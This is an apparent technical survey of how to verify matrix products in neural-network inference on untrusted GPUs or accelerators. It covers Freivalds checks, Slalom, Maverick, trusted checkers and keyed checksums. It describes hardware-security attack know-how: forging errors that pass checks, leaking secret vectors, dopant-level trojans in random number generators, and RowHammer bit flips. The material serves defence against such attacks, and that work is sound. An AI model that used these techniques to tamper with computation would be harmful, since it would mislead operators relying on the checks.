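A language model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. When it serves a single user, each step multiplies a row of activations a by each k×n weight matrix B to get an output c = aB. A Freivalds check with a new random vector r saves no work here, because computing Br takes as many multiplications as computing c.

With fixed weights, however, the checker can compute Br once and use it for every token. But r is then no longer fresh, so the checker has to keep it secret for as long as it is in use, while the attacker watches which wrong answers pass.

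### Slalom's stored check

Tramèr and Boneh built Slalom on this idea. The checker runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected part of a processor that keeps secrets from the rest of the machine. Before any requests arrive, it draws r and computes Br from weights it trusts. For each output it then tests whether

c·r = a·(Br),

which takes n multiplications on the left and k on the right. For a 4096×4096 matrix that is 8,192 multiplications instead of 16.8 million. The checker also no longer reads the weights, which would otherwise take most of its time.

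In the 3×3 example with r = (3, 20, 11) and arithmetic modulo 31, the stored vector Br is (28, 25, 12). For the second row of activations, a = (3, 1, 2), the test gives:

```
                     returned c      c·r   a·(Br)

correct              15   5  13       9      9
one wrong entry      15   5  29      30      9
replaced weights     15  10   8      23      9
```

The last line comes from weights that a trojan replaced without changing their row sums. The check rejects them because the stored vector was computed from the original weights. The checker never loads the weights again after setup, so a trojan in the loading circuit cannot feed it altered ones later. However, the copy used at setup must be genuine.

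The checker also needs the correct a. Slalom ensures this by processing the layers one at a time. The TEE sends a to the GPU, checks the returned c, applies the nonlinear function itself and uses the result as the next layer's a. The nonlinear steps make up only about 1.5% of the computation in VGG16, an image classifier with 16 layers.

Slalom uses two secret vectors per layer, with entries between −2¹⁹ and 2¹⁹, so a wrong output passes with a probability of about 1 in 2⁴⁰, or 1 in a trillion. One vector with 2⁴⁰ possible values per entry would be equally strong, but multiplying its entries by 24-bit numbers could produce results above 2⁵³, where double-precision arithmetic can't represent every integer exactly. For a 50-layer network, Tramèr and Boneh add up the layers' probabilities and get less than 1 in 22 billion. This bound is cautious because Slalom aborts at the first failed check,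 so an attacker succeeds only if the first wrong layer passes, which still has a probability of about 1 in a trillion.

The check data can be much smaller than the model. VGG16's weights take 550 MB, while one stored vector per layer takes 36 MB. Br is as long as the layer's input, and all layers can share the same r. Slalom's two vectors would double this to about 73 MB. The saving comes mostly from fully connected layers, where k numbers replace kn weights. A convolution applies the same few weights across an image, so its input can be larger than its weights. In MobileNet, a network designed for phones, the layer inputs add up to 5.5 million numbers and the weights to 4.2 million.

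### What the attacker learns from reuse

A correct answer passes for every value of the secret vector r, so the attacker can learn about r only from wrong answers, and a rejected one reveals very little. Suppose the attacker adds an error e to the output, and r is uniform over a field with p elements. A rejection shows that e·r is not zero, which rules out 1/p of the possible values of r. After q rejections, at least a fraction 1 − q/p of them remain, so the next attempt passes with probability at most 1/(p − q). In a 31-bit field, a million rejections raise the attacker's chance on the next attempt by 0.05% of its original value.

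Until an attempt passes, the attacker sees only rejections, so they could have written the whole list of attempts in advance, choosing each one on the assumption that all the earlier ones failed. Nothing on this list depends on r, so each attempt passes with probability at most 1/p, and the chance that any of q attempts passes is at most q/p. Tramèr and Boneh likewise state that using one secret n times increases the attacker's chance of success by at most a factor of n.

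The attacker can nearly reach this bound by adding 1 to the first entry and subtracting x from the second, trying a different x each time. The altered result passes the check when r₁ = x·r₂ modulo p. With r = (3, 20, 11) and p = 31, this happens at x = 11, which changes 15, 5, 13 to 16, −6, 13. In a 31-bit field, the attack would take about a billion attempts on average, and each failed attempt would raise an alarm.

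**An accepted forgery helps the attacker far more than a rejection.** It shows that e·r = 0, which doesn't depend on the activations, so the attacker can add e, or any multiple of it, to every later output of that layer without risk. If all layers share r, the error also works in every other layer of the same width. If r were redrawn for each check, a forgery that passed once would be no more likely to pass again.

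The checker can limit the attacker to one attempt per secret by stopping at the first failure and drawing a new r before it resumes. The first wrong answer then either passes, with probability at most 1/p, or causes r to be replaced. This is practical in exact arithmetic because it causes no false alarms. If accidental faults are too frequent to stop each time, the checker can keep the same secret through many rejections by using two vectors in a 31-bit field. Even after a million rejections, the chance that any wrong answer has passed is at most about 1 in 4 trillion.

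Redrawing r only after alarms is not enough, because an accepted forgery raises no alarm. Redrawing it on a regular schedule limits how long such a forgery can remain useful. It also limits the damage if r leaks in some other way, such as through the checker's power consumption. Br has to stay secret too, because anyone who has the weights may be able to use it to solve for r.

All this assumes that the attacker learns only whether an answer passed. If the checker writes the size of the mismatch to a log that the attacker can read, an error of 1 in the jth entry reveals rⱼ, and n such errors, one in each entry, reveal the whole vector. Timing can also leak information. If a checker with two vectors stops as soon as the first one fails, an attacker who measures the delay can defeat the vectors one at a time, which takes a few billion attempts instead of billions of billions.

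Reusing a secret is much more dangerous when the check has a tolerance. In floating point, a pass shows that e·r is small rather than zero, so the attacker can measure r by varying the size of the error. If r has Gaussian entries, an attacker who changes one output entry can halve the range of possible sizes for rⱼ with each attempt, narrowing it by a factor of 1,000 in ten attempts. About half of those attempts would raise an alarm, but a checker that kept the same r would soon reveal all of it. Stored secrets should therefore be used with integer or finite-field arithmetic.

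### How far Maverick's objection goes

Merbaum and colleagues object that Slalom's secret state leaks over a bounded number of queries, and they designed Maverick to work without secret state. Their objection hardly conflicts with Tramèr and Boneh's claim. The secret leaks at a rate of about 1/p per rejected wrong answer, and the factor of n in their claim accounts for this. Correct answers leak nothing, however many there are, so the word "queries" is misleading.

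The objection is stronger when the checker must keep answering after failures, when the field is small, or when the same secret must stay hidden for years on hardware that might leak it. It is weaker when the checker stops after a failure and draws a new secret. Merbaum and colleagues follow a similar policy in their main experiments, where the client computes its secret check vectors ahead of time and reuses them for all requests. They suggest replacing the vectors after the client detects cheating, or after every request as an extra precaution. Maverick's practical advantage is that replacing them takes little computation.

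### A fresh challenge through an error-correcting code

A checker could save work by drawing an r that is mostly zeros. With 31 nonzero entries, computing Br requires only 31 columns of B. But the check then ignores the outputs for all the other columns. In a layer with 4,096 outputs, a single wrong entry would go undetected more than 99% of the time.

Maverick first spreads the error. Let G be the matrix of an error-correcting code that turns n numbers into N. If the output is wrong by e, the encoded output is wrong by eG. A good code guarantees that eG has many nonzero entries even if e has only one. The checker then draws a sparse vector z of length N and tests whether

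(cG)z = a((BG)z).

This is a Freivalds check with a dense vector r = Gz. The checker can still compute Br quickly if it has the table BG, because it only combines the few columns of BG that z selects.

Merbaum and colleagues use a code with N = 8n. It repeats each number eight times, shuffles the copies, multiplies them by random factors and replaces them with running totals. It then does the last three steps again. The running totals spread errors, since one wrong number affects every total after it. The code is designed so that at least half the entries of eG are nonzero for any error.

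The check can then miss an error in two ways. The 31 entries of eG selected by z may all be zero, with probability at most (1/2)³¹, or some may be nonzero but have a weighted sum of zero, with probability at most 1/(p − 1). In Maverick's 31-bit field these probabilities add up to about 1 in a billion, and two independent rounds reduce the risk to about 1 in 10¹⁸. Because the shuffles and factors in G are random, there is also a small chance that the code spreads errors less well than intended.

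G and the weights are public, so the table BG is public too. A model's publisher can compute it once for everyone, and anyone can recompute it to check it. The only secret is z, which the checker can draw after the accelerator has returned c and then throw away. The table must still be protected from alteration, because a trojan that replaced both the weights and the table with a matching pair would pass the check.

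For one 4096×4096 matrix and two rounds of checking in the 31-bit field, the operation counts in the Maverick paper lead to this comparison:

| | Fresh random vector | Stored secret | Fresh sparse challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work per output, relative to computing it | 200% | 0.1% | 1.9% |
| Numbers the checker stores | 16.8 million | 16,384 | 134 million |
| Secret between requests | none | r and Br | none |
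| Chance that a wrong output passes | 1 in 4 × 10¹⁸ | 1 in 4 × 10¹⁸ | about 1 in 10¹⁸ |

The stored secret needs by far the least work and memory. The sparse challenge takes about twenty times as much work and thousands of times as much storage, but it doesn't require a long-lived secret.

Most of the remaining work is combining columns of the table, which the checker can also delegate. In Maverick's batch version, the client sends z to the server, which combines the columns for many matrices at once. Revealing z is safe because the outputs being tested are already fixed. The client then checks the server's answer with a second code and a second sparse challenge, which it draws after the server replies.

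### Maverick's timings

Merbaum and colleagues timed the method on a single thread of an Intel server processor, excluding communication. For a matrix with n = 2¹⁴ rows and columns, the client needed 7.27 milliseconds, compared with 135.12 milliseconds for computing the product itself. The client's time included 3.31 milliseconds for hiding the input from the server, a step that a defence against trojans may not need. Verification alone took 3.95 milliseconds, about 1/34 of the time for computing the product.

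How much time verification saves depends on the matrix size. At n = 4,096, verification took 0.91 milliseconds, while computing the product took 8.24 milliseconds. At n = 1,024, both took 0.25 milliseconds, so checking saved no time. These figures also assume that the client would otherwise compute the product on its own processor thread, and a GPU would compute it in much less than 135 milliseconds.

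Preparing the tables for the largest matrix took about 273 seconds, including the part for hiding inputs. That is roughly 2,000 times as long as one multiplication, so a client that prepares the tables itself saves time overall only after about 2,100 tokens.

For complete language models, Merbaum and colleagues report that clients generated tokens with Qwen3-32B 81 to 270 times faster when a remote A100 GPU did the matrix products than when they ran the model locally. One client was a laptop without a separate GPU, and the other was a desktop with a 16 GB GPU. Neither could hold the model in memory, so the local runs kept reading weights from disk, and a 128-token answer took nearly an hour on the laptop. With the remote GPU, the laptop produced 8 tokens per second and the desktop 18.

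The speedup therefore mostly reflects the benefit of using someone else's GPU. Checking was fast, taking 8.5 milliseconds per token on the laptop and 4.8 on the desktop. The network was the main limit, because the server had to send the laptop 13.8 MB of outputs per token. As in Slalom, the client needs the output of every product to repeat the nonlinear steps and obtain the next input itself. These runs also used stored secrets, so they support Slalom's kind of check as much as the sparse one. For a model with 32 GB of 8-bit weights, the laptop kept only 84 MB of check data and scaling factors, plus a 1.57 GB table that turns tokens into numbers.

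A separate test on the desktop used new secrets for every request. The ordinary method, which draws a random r and recomputes Br for every matrix, took more than 7 seconds to prepare them, mostly because it had to read the weights from disk. Maverick took about 1.5 seconds and read only 747 MB, but it needed a 256 GB table. Both methods did this work in the background. On short requests, Maverick sustained 1.5 to 3 times the throughput of the ordinary method, while the two were equally fast for a 512-token prompt with a 128-token answer. An operator whose requests are usually long can therefore redraw ordinary secrets between requests with little slowdown and do without the large table.

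For prompts, the client can also merge checks by multiplying each token's input and output by a secret random number, adding up the results and checking one equation per matrix. If any output was wrong, the merged output is also wrong, except with probability 1/p.

### A trusted GPU with untrusted help

Merbaum and colleagues also tested an arrangement closer to a data centre with suspect accelerators. A trusted GPU sends the matrix multiplications to an untrusted GPU in the same machine, checks the results and does the remaining computation itself. The trusted GPU adds a random-looking mask to every input before sending it, then removes the mask's effect from the result.

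On Qwen2.5-72B, with one trusted and one untrusted H200, this produced 18 to 22 tokens per second. The trusted GPU spent 19 to 27 milliseconds on each token, and the untrusted GPU spent 22. MOSAIC, a system for the same arrangement that uses three untrusted GPUs, produced fewer than 2 tokens per second and took 43 milliseconds of trusted time. But MOSAIC also hides the model and prepares its masks while serving the request, whereas Maverick's figures leave out mask preparation. MOSAIC does not check the results.

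Masking might also hinder trojans triggered by a particular pattern in the activations, because the masked values look random. It would not affect trojans triggered by an operation count or a memory address. The defender still needs a trusted GPU, and the one used in this test was as powerful as the suspect GPU.

### Related designs

*SLIP-SEC* (Jain, Lokam and colleagues, 2025) uses a stored check in a protocol meant mainly to prevent model theft. The protocol splits each weight matrix into two matrices that add up to it. The trusted side keeps the one that carries most of the model's value, and the untrusted device receives the other. The trusted side multiplies the device's matrix by k secret vectors in advance and later compares k pairs of inner products per layer. Jain, Lokam and colleagues prove that a wrong result goes undetected in a network of L layers with probability at most L/pᵏ.

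This bound covers a single inference, and Jain and colleagues do not analyse reusing the same vectors across many requests. The counting argument for reuse also applies here, provided the device learns only whether its answers passed. Supplying their masks takes more computation than the check, because every new mask requires another matrix-vector product in advance.

In *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026), the client verifies results using information that the model's owner publishes with the weights. For Llama 2-70B, the client stores 179 MB instead of 140 GB. Two servers share the work, and neither learns the request unless they collude. According to Merbaum and colleagues, the check also needs a trusted party to set it up, who must not collude with the server doing the computation. Its guarantee holds only against attackers with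 limited computing power, while Slalom's and Maverick's checks hold even against attackers with unlimited computing power, as long as their random numbers are truly random. Using two servers would be weak protection if both contained chips from the same compromised factory.

LambdaClass' *CommitLLM* uses stored secrets to audit a model provider's computation. The provider runs the model normally and commits to a record of the computation. When the verifier challenges it, the provider opens the requested parts of the record, and the verifier checks their matrix products with secret vectors. The Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems, which developed it with LambdaClass, reports that a routine audit of Llama 70B, which covers ten layers, takes 1.3 milliseconds per token on an ordinary processor. Checking a full token takes about 10 milliseconds. Recording the computation slows generation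 by 12 to 14%.

### When neither operand is fixed

Attention multiplies activations by other activations, so it has no fixed weight matrix B for which the client could compute Br in advance. Maverick's client computes attention itself. This work grows with the length of the text, and on the laptop the client's computation became the bottleneck for prompts longer than about 2,000 tokens. CommitLLM's verifier repeats the attention calculation and accepts small differences.

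In exact arithmetic, a stored secret could still help, because a model generating text keeps its old key vectors and adds one for each new token. It multiplies the current query by every key to get the attention scores. A checker can multiply each key by its own secret number and keep a running sum of the results, adding one term per token. It then multiplies each score by the same secret number as its key, adds up the results, and compares the total with the query times the running sum. With T keys of length d, this takes about T + 2d multiplications instead of Td. The checker needs a trusted copy of each key when it first appears.

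Training is harder because every step changes the weights, so the stored Br goes out of date. Tramèr and Boneh leave verifiable training as an open problem, but they expect very large batches to be the most efficient approach. Each step's check has to compute Br only once, however many rows of activations the batch contains, so computing Br takes a smaller share of the computation as the batch grows. The backward pass needs two more products per layer, one for the gradient of the activations and one for the gradient of the weights, and each needs its own check.

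With gradient descent, the simplest training rule, the checker could update Br instead of recomputing it. Each step replaces B with B − ηAᵀD, where η is the step size and D holds the gradients of the layer's outputs. The new stored vector is therefore Br − ηAᵀ(Dr), and the checker has already computed Aᵀ(Dr) if it used r to check the weight gradient. This shortcut doesn't work with widely used optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each weight's update separately, or when the new weights are rounded.

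Tramèr and Boneh point out that converting weights to integers for exact arithmetic is harder during training than for a finished network, because the weights change greatly in size. A check on floating-point training would need a tolerance, so it would also need a fresh vector at every step. Fine-tuning is easier to check if the original weights stay frozen and only small added matrices change. The checker can then keep Br for the forward pass and a similar vector, made from the transpose of B, for the backward pass.

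## Putting the checker on hardware the trojan does not control

If the accelerator chip draws or stores the secret vector r, that vector may be a few wires away from the trojan. Lee and colleagues describe some trojans that leak information through backdoor channels and others that alter outputs. A trojan that did both could read two entries of r, which is enough to build an error that cancels in the check.

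A trojan that can hold the checker's final signal at "pass" does not need to craft errors that satisfy the checksum. In *Stealthy dopant-level hardware Trojans*, Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues (2014) considered this attack on a chip's built-in self-test but preferred a different one, because a self-test that never reports a manufacturing defect would look suspicious. A Freivalds check that never fails would not look suspicious, because in exact arithmetic it should never fail on healthy hardware. A stuck signal therefore looks the same as years of correct results.

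An operator can test for a stuck signal by occasionally corrupting a product and confirming that the alarm goes off. This test catches a signal that is always stuck, but not a trojan that forces "pass" only when it has inserted an error of its own. The comparison therefore has to run on hardware the trojan does not control.

### A random source that passes its tests

Becker and colleagues' preferred attack shows why the random source has to move too. Their trojan, first presented in 2013, targets a design derived from the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. It changes the doping of a few existing transistors, meaning the impurities that determine how the silicon conducts, so that chosen storage cells each output a constant 0 or 1. It adds no transistors or wires.

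The generator collects noise from a physical source and uses it to refresh two 128-bit values, a key K and a counter c. It then encrypts c under K with the AES cipher and outputs the result as the random number. The trojan fixes all of K and all but n bits of c at constants the attacker knows. The output still looks random because AES scrambles its input thoroughly. With n = 32, the generator passed every test in the standard suite from NIST, the US standards institute, although each 128-bit number had only about 4.3 billion possible values.

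The chip also tests itself whenever it powers up. It feeds a known input through the generator and compares a 32-bit checksum of the output with a stored value. The attacker can simulate this test before manufacture and try different constants until the checksum matches, which takes a few billion attempts. The altered chip then passes the self-test, which still catches ordinary defects.

Suppose a checker expands one of these weakened numbers into a vector r with 4,096 entries in a 31-bit field. As the earlier argument about short seeds showed, an attacker can prepare one error that passes for 4,095 of the 4.3 billion seeds. That is about 1 in a million, compared with the 1 in 2 billion expected from the field size alone. Three vectors should lower the risk to about 1 in 10²⁸, but if they come from the same seed, a prepared error still passes about once in 3 million attempts. The risk is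 greater if r is a stored secret and the checker derives anything visible from the same seed, because an attacker can then try all 4.3 billion seeds on an ordinary computer and recover r.

One remedy is to combine the outputs of several random number generators with exclusive-or, which gives 1 where two bits differ. *Implementing Trojan-Resilient Hardware from (Mostly) Untrusted Components Designed by Colluding Manufacturers* (Bronchain, Dassy et al., 2018) explains that the combined number is unpredictable if at least one input is. The generators must not have access to each other's outputs, because the last one could then cancel the rest.

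### What the checker must hold

The trusted checker needs control of everything in this table:

| Item | What a trojan could do with it |
|---|---|
| Random source | Restrict r to a small set of vectors |
| Secret vector r | Choose errors that cancel |
| Reference weights, or the stored vector Br | Replace the weights and adjust the check data to match |
| Activations | Change the input before the check begins |
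| Frozen result C | Show the checker one result and the next layer another |
| Comparison | Report a match |
| Alarm path | Block the alarm, or release the result anyway |

The large items can stay in ordinary memory, encrypted in a way that lets the checker detect any change. Only a short key has to be kept inside the checker. An attacker might still replace a page with an older version that the checker wrote, so the checker also needs a version number or counter that nobody can reset. Xue and colleagues leave these attacks out of scope unless the system has a trusted counter.

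A failed check has to stop the output or the chip, as well as notify someone. In Xue and colleagues' design, a release guard holds back every output until it passes its check. *Verifiable ASICs* (Wahby, Howald and colleagues, 2016) suggests a kill switch for a chip that returns wrong answers or stops responding. It also requires that the suspect chip connect only to the checker, and notes that the two might need separate power supplies and shielding so that secrets do not leak through power use or radio emissions. The isolation requirement is hard to meet in a data centre, where accelerators normally exchange data directly. If an accelerator can send its results to another machine without going through the checker, an alarm may come too late.

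### A slow trusted chip beside a fast one

Wahby and colleagues proposed a general way to use a fast chip from an untrusted factory. In their system, Zebra, a fast ASIC (a chip made for one particular job) does the computation, and a slower one, from an older factory that the buyer trusts, checks it. The fast chip returns its result and then responds to random challenges about each layer of the calculation. The slow chip accepts the result only if the responses are consistent with each other, the input and the output. For a calculation with 20 layers of 16,384 operations each, in a field of about 2⁶¹ elements, their formula puts the chance of accepting a wrong result at about 1 in 10¹⁵.

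The slow, trusted chip could do the whole calculation itself, so Zebra is worthwhile only if the two chips together use fewer resources than the slow chip would alone. Answering the questions takes the fast, untrusted chip far more work than doing the calculation. Wahby and colleagues found that Zebra breaks even only if the slow chip's manufacturing technology is more than a decade behind the fast chip's and the calculation consists naturally of tens of thousands of additions and multiplications in a finite field.

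In their main comparison, Wahby and colleagues paired a trusted chip with 350-nanometre features and an untrusted one with 7-nanometre features. On a number-theoretic transform, a relative of the Fourier transform, Zebra roughly matched the trusted chip working alone at 1,024 points and did two to three times better on larger sizes. At 1,024 points, the trusted chip's share of the computation used 2,700 microjoules and the fast chip's used 10. Even where Zebra matches the trusted chip, it uses orders of magnitude more energy than the fast chip would without a check. These figures come from a model calibrated with circuit simulations, because Wahby and colleagues did not manufacture the chips.

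The comparison also leaves out the work of preparing the questions. A trusted party prepares them in advance and delivers them on an encrypted hard drive. At 10,000 calculations per second, a 10-terabyte drive lasts about a day. A follow-up paper, *Full Accounting for Verifiable Outsourcing* (Wahby, Ji and colleagues, 2017), calls the daily deliveries "preposterous" and presents Giraffe, a system that includes the preparation in its accounting. Giraffe breaks even on operating costs when it runs about 30 copies of the same calculation in parallel, again only with a large technology gap.

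Zebra's stored questions illustrate a risk for any checkers that share secrets. A malicious chip can deliberately fail a check at a moment that depends on the questions it has received, and if that failure affects what other chips receive, it leaks a little information about those questions to them. Wahby and colleagues therefore treat every question that a failed pair has used as public. An operator who gives many checkers the same secret vector should replace it everywhere after one alarm, even if the failure looks like an ordinary fault.

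Checking matrix products avoids most of Zebra's overhead because a Freivalds check needs no proof from the accelerator, which multiplies as usual. This saves computation whenever checking a product takes the trusted chip less work than computing it. The trusted chip can be old or new, though its age limits how fast it can check.

### A protected processor beside a GPU

Slalom's checker ran in a TEE on an Intel desktop processor, while an Nvidia graphics card computed the linear layers. Tramèr and Boneh report 6 to 20 times higher throughput than when the whole network ran in the TEE. The gain was largest for VGG16, at 20.3 times. For MobileNet, it was 6.4 times with a version modified to suit the check better and 3.6 times with the standard version.

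Slalom is still slower than an unchecked GPU, which was more than 50 times as fast as the TEE. With MobileNet, the GPU classified about 900 images per second and the TEE classified 16. Slalom's 3.6-fold gain over the TEE brings that to about 58 images per second, so checking made this network about 16 times slower than on the GPU alone. For VGG16, the same ratios imply a slowdown of at least 2.5 times.

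The GPU accounted for at most 10% of Slalom's running time, so a faster GPU would have helped little. The TEE ran on a single processor thread with 128 megabytes of protected memory, and these limits explain much of the slowdown. On the same processor outside the TEE, checking VGG16 with stored secrets was 19.5 times as fast as computing it, and the speedup for MobileNet rose to 8.9 times.

Slalom also moves over 50 megabytes of data between the two processors for each VGG16 inference, mostly because the linear layers produce 13.6 million output numbers, or 54 megabytes at four bytes each. Tramèr and Boneh consider this prohibitive unless the processors are in the same machine.

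A TEE protects the check from hostile software, including the operating system, but its owner still has to trust the processor's maker. The TEE can also leak secrets. Tramèr and Boneh cite attacks that extract them from Intel's TEE by exploiting speculative execution, the work a processor does before it has determined whether the result is needed. Anyone who extracts r this way can forge results that pass the check. Tramèr and Boneh regard most other leaks as a minor concern for neural networks, which perform the same operations whatever the data.

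The trusted module that Xue and colleagues designed shares the GPU's die, which makes the link short and the module cheap. They estimate that the whole module would occupy 0.046% of the area of an Nvidia A100, with protection against malicious hosts accounting for 0.145 square millimetres of it. Their speed figures come from a model rather than a manufactured chip. A factory that added a trojan to the GPU would also be making the module, so the design protects much better against software attacks than against attacks during manufacture. The trusted-GPU arrangement that Merbaum and colleagues timed keeps the trusted and untrusted chips separate, but it requires a second powerful GPU.

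### A trusted circuit of a few hundred gates

In *Private Circuits III*, Dziembowski, Faust and Standaert (2016) asked how little hardware a buyer must trust. Their design relies on testing and making real use look the same as a test, rather than on checking results mathematically.

A small trusted circuit, called the master, splits each input into random-looking shares and sends them to three untrusted chips, which compute the result jointly without any of them seeing the input. An attacker therefore cannot activate a trojan by sending a special input. A trojan could still count how many times its chip is used and activate at a set number. To make this unlikely to succeed, the buyer tests each chip a secret random number of times, up to a limit t, and then uses it only n times, with n much smaller than t. A trojan set to activate on one particular use will probably do so during testing,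 where the buyer sees it, or after the buyer has stopped using the chip. The chance that it activates during the n real uses is at most n/t.

The buyer then runs several groups of three chips, and the master takes a majority vote. With λ groups, the chance of a wrong output is at most (4n/t)^⌈λ/2⌉, because about half of the groups would have to fail. All the untrusted chips can come from the same malicious factory.

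Bronchain and colleagues built one group of three commercial reconfigurable chips for about $120, with a fourth chip as the master. The prototype encrypted data with AES at 2.3 megabits per second. The master needed a few hundred gates, a tenth the size of the smallest published AES circuits.

The system needs long testing for a short period of use. Bronchain and colleagues calculate that with 13 groups and a week of testing, it could encrypt one gigabit with a failure probability of at most 2⁻⁸⁹. This would take about 22 seconds, assuming faster links between the chips, which they expect would raise the speed about twentyfold. That might be acceptable for generating a few important keys, but not for a neural network that runs all day. Splitting every multiplication among three chips would also multiply the work, and the chips would have to exchange data through the master. For an accelerator,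 the master is more useful as a model for the voting and alarm circuits, which can be very small.

### How much data must reach the checker

A separate checker depends on its link to the accelerator. The following budget is for one layer of a hypothetical language model with activations of width 4,096 and a feed-forward width of 16,384. The checker uses stored secrets and computes attention and the other nonlinear steps itself, as in Slalom. It sends inputs as 8-bit integers and receives results as 32-bit integers.

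| Product | Numbers sent per token | Numbers returned per token |
|---|---|---|
| Queries, keys and values | 4,096 | 12,288 |
| Attention output | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| First feed-forward product | 4,096 | 16,384 |
| Second feed-forward product | 16,384 | 4,096 |
| Total | 28,672 | 36,864 |
| Bytes | 28,672 | 147,456 |

Most of the traffic is returned results. A model with 32 such layers sends back 4.7 megabytes per token, which is consistent with the 13.8 megabytes that Merbaum and colleagues reported for the much larger Qwen3-32B.

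The layer's products take about 403 million additions and multiplications per token, so each returned byte covers roughly 2,700 operations. Dividing an accelerator's speed by 2,700 therefore gives the link speed it needs:

| Link speed | Tokens per second | Accelerator speed it can keep up with |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabyte per second | 212 | 2.7 trillion operations per second |
| 50 gigabytes per second | 10,600 | 137 trillion |
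| 400 gigabytes per second | 84,800 | 1,090 trillion |

An Nvidia H20 processing long prompts at its full speed of 145 trillion operations per second would need about 53 gigabytes per second of traffic. Wider models are easier to check, because doubling every width doubles the traffic but quadruples the arithmetic.

Generating text for one user needs much less bandwidth. The accelerator then spends most of its time reading weights, and reading 6.4 gigabytes of 8-bit weights at 4 terabytes per second takes 1.6 milliseconds per token. Returning the results at that rate takes only 2.9 gigabytes per second. Delay is the bigger problem, because each layer needs four exchanges with the checker, or 128 per token. If each exchange adds ten microseconds, the total is 1.3 milliseconds, nearly doubling the time per token.

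The checker could avoid this wait by running slightly behind the accelerator. Wahby and colleagues mention checking an untrusted accelerator's outputs with some lag. The accelerator would compute the nonlinear steps itself and continue, while the checker repeated those steps from the returned products and released the text only after every check had passed. Both sides would have to compute the nonlinear steps identically, including the rounding. The user would still wait for the last check, but the accelerator would not stop 128 times per token.

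### The checker's own supply chain

Anyone who designs, manufactures or delivers the checker could add a trojan to it too. The usual reply is that the checker can be a small, slow chip, which a buyer can order from a different factory and inspect more thoroughly. This is a good argument, but its strength depends on how slow the chip can be.

With one stored vector per matrix, the checker needs 65,536 multiplications per layer and token, which is 1/3,072 of the accelerator's. At 10,600 tokens per second, that is still 22 billion multiplications per second. Wahby and colleagues give the size, speed and energy use of a multiplier for a 61-bit field in two manufacturing technologies. Scaling up their figures gives the following:

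| Technology of the checker | Tokens per second | Area of the multipliers | Power of the multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 nanometres | 10,600 | 1,560 mm² | 4,900 watts |
| 350 nanometres | 212 | 31 mm² | 98 watts |
| 45 nanometres | 10,600 | 3.5 mm² | 4.7 watts |

A very old chip factory could make a checker for one slow stream of text but not for a busy accelerator. At 45 nanometres, still many generations behind the 7 nanometres in Wahby and colleagues' main comparison, the multipliers easily fit on a small chip. Attention, the nonlinear steps and memory would add to the hardware needed, while a smaller field would reduce it.

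Buying the checker and the accelerator from different factories limits what a single trojan can do. An uncompromised checker still checks the results of a compromised accelerator, and a checker trojan that only forces a "pass" doesn't change any results. But in Slalom the checker also computes the nonlinear steps, so a trojan in the checker could alter the results directly. A buyer can reduce this risk by giving the checker as few tasks as possible, but every task left to the accelerator then needs its own check.

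Inspection also works better on a small checker. One common method compares a chip's power use with that of a chip known to be clean. According to Becker and colleagues, the smallest trojan this method can typically find is between a ten-thousandth and a thousandth of the size of the whole design. For a checker with a million gates, that is 100 to 1,000 gates. On an accelerator with ten billion gates, a trojan of a million gates could escape detection.

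A trojan that only changes doping adds no gates, but the changes are visible under a scanning electron microscope. Becker and colleagues had expected such a trojan to escape optical inspection, since the wiring and the visible shapes of the transistors stay the same. In *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits*, Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues (2014) removed the upper layers of a test chip that used the same principle and could tell all four combinations of doping apart under the microscope. The method needs up to 16 times as many images as inspecting a metal layer, so it is much less work for a chip of a few square millimetres than for a large accelerator.

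This inspection destroys the chip, so the buyer can examine only a sample. Inspecting ten chips at random would miss the trojan about once in a thousand times if the factory put it in half of the chips, but 90% of the time if the factory put it in one chip in a hundred. The buyer should therefore choose the sample after delivery and assign the remaining chips to machines at random, so that nobody in the supply chain can choose which accelerator gets a bad checker.

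## Adding a key to the checksum

A keyed checksum uses a secret key to hide part of the check. The key may determine which numbers share a sum, which of them the checker adds or subtracts, or the value of a tag. Engineers use keyed checksums to detect changes to weights stored in memory, and also to detect errors in a result while the accelerator computes it. A scheme that works well for one of these purposes may not help with the other at all.

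### Secret sums over stored weights

Keyed checks on weights mostly target bit-flip attacks. In a common method called RowHammer, an attacker accesses one row of a memory chip so often that bits in neighbouring rows flip. The attacker picks the few bits that do the most damage. *RADAR* (Li, Rakin and colleagues, 2021) reports that ten such flips cut the accuracy of ResNet-18, an image classifier, from around 70% to 0.18%.

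Most of the flips hit the top bit of an 8-bit weight, which changes the weight by 128. RADAR therefore adds up the weights in groups and stores only two bits of each sum, the ones that count 128s and 256s. An odd number of top-bit flips in a group changes the 128s bit, and two flips in the same direction change the 256s bit. But if one weight rises by 128 and another in the same group falls by 128, the sum stays the same.

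Li and colleagues add two secrets to make this harder to exploit. The first is a 16-bit key that decides which weights the checker adds and which it subtracts, so opposite flips cancel only if both weights have the same sign in the sum. With random signs, that happens half the time. The second is the spacing between weights in the same group. An attacker who doesn't know the spacing doesn't know which flips can cancel. They assume the attacker knows that the defender uses a checksum but knows neither secret.

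On ResNet-18, RADAR caught about 9.6 of every 10 flips. Setting every suspicious group of 512 weights to zero restored accuracy to 60.7%. The check added 1.8% to the running time and needed 5.6 kilobytes of on-chip storage. Li and colleagues also tested an attacker who added ten opposite flips to cancel the first ten. On a smaller network, the secret spacing kept the detection rate close to its usual level.

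The 16-bit sign key is short for groups of this size. If its bits repeat, weights 16 places apart within a group always get the same sign, and an attacker who discovered the spacing could choose flips that cancel out under any key.

*HASHTAG* (Javaheripi and Koushanfar, 2021) replaces the sum with an 8-bit hash. For each weight in the layer, the checker combines the weight with a running value by exclusive-or, then looks up the result in a shuffled table of 256 values to get the next running value. Changing one weight always changes the final hash, because each step is reversible. If two weights change, only one value of the later weight restores the original hash, so the hash matches by chance with probability 1/256.

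The secrets are the stored hash values and the order in which the weights enter the hash. The attacker may know the hash function and which layers the checker examines. The 1/256 figure applies to an attacker who does not try to preserve the hash. Anyone who knew the order and the stored values could calculate the one value that restores the hash. The order may also be easy to guess. Javaheripi and Koushanfar's example runs through a convolution layer's weights along a different dimension first, and a four-dimensional array has only 24 possible orderings of its dimensions.

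HASHTAG detected all the attacks on six networks while examining between one and five layers of each. On ResNet-18, it took 0.7 milliseconds, compared with 198.5 for running the network on a small GPU. But the test attack was not designed to avoid the examined layers, even though the assumed attacker knows which layers are examined.

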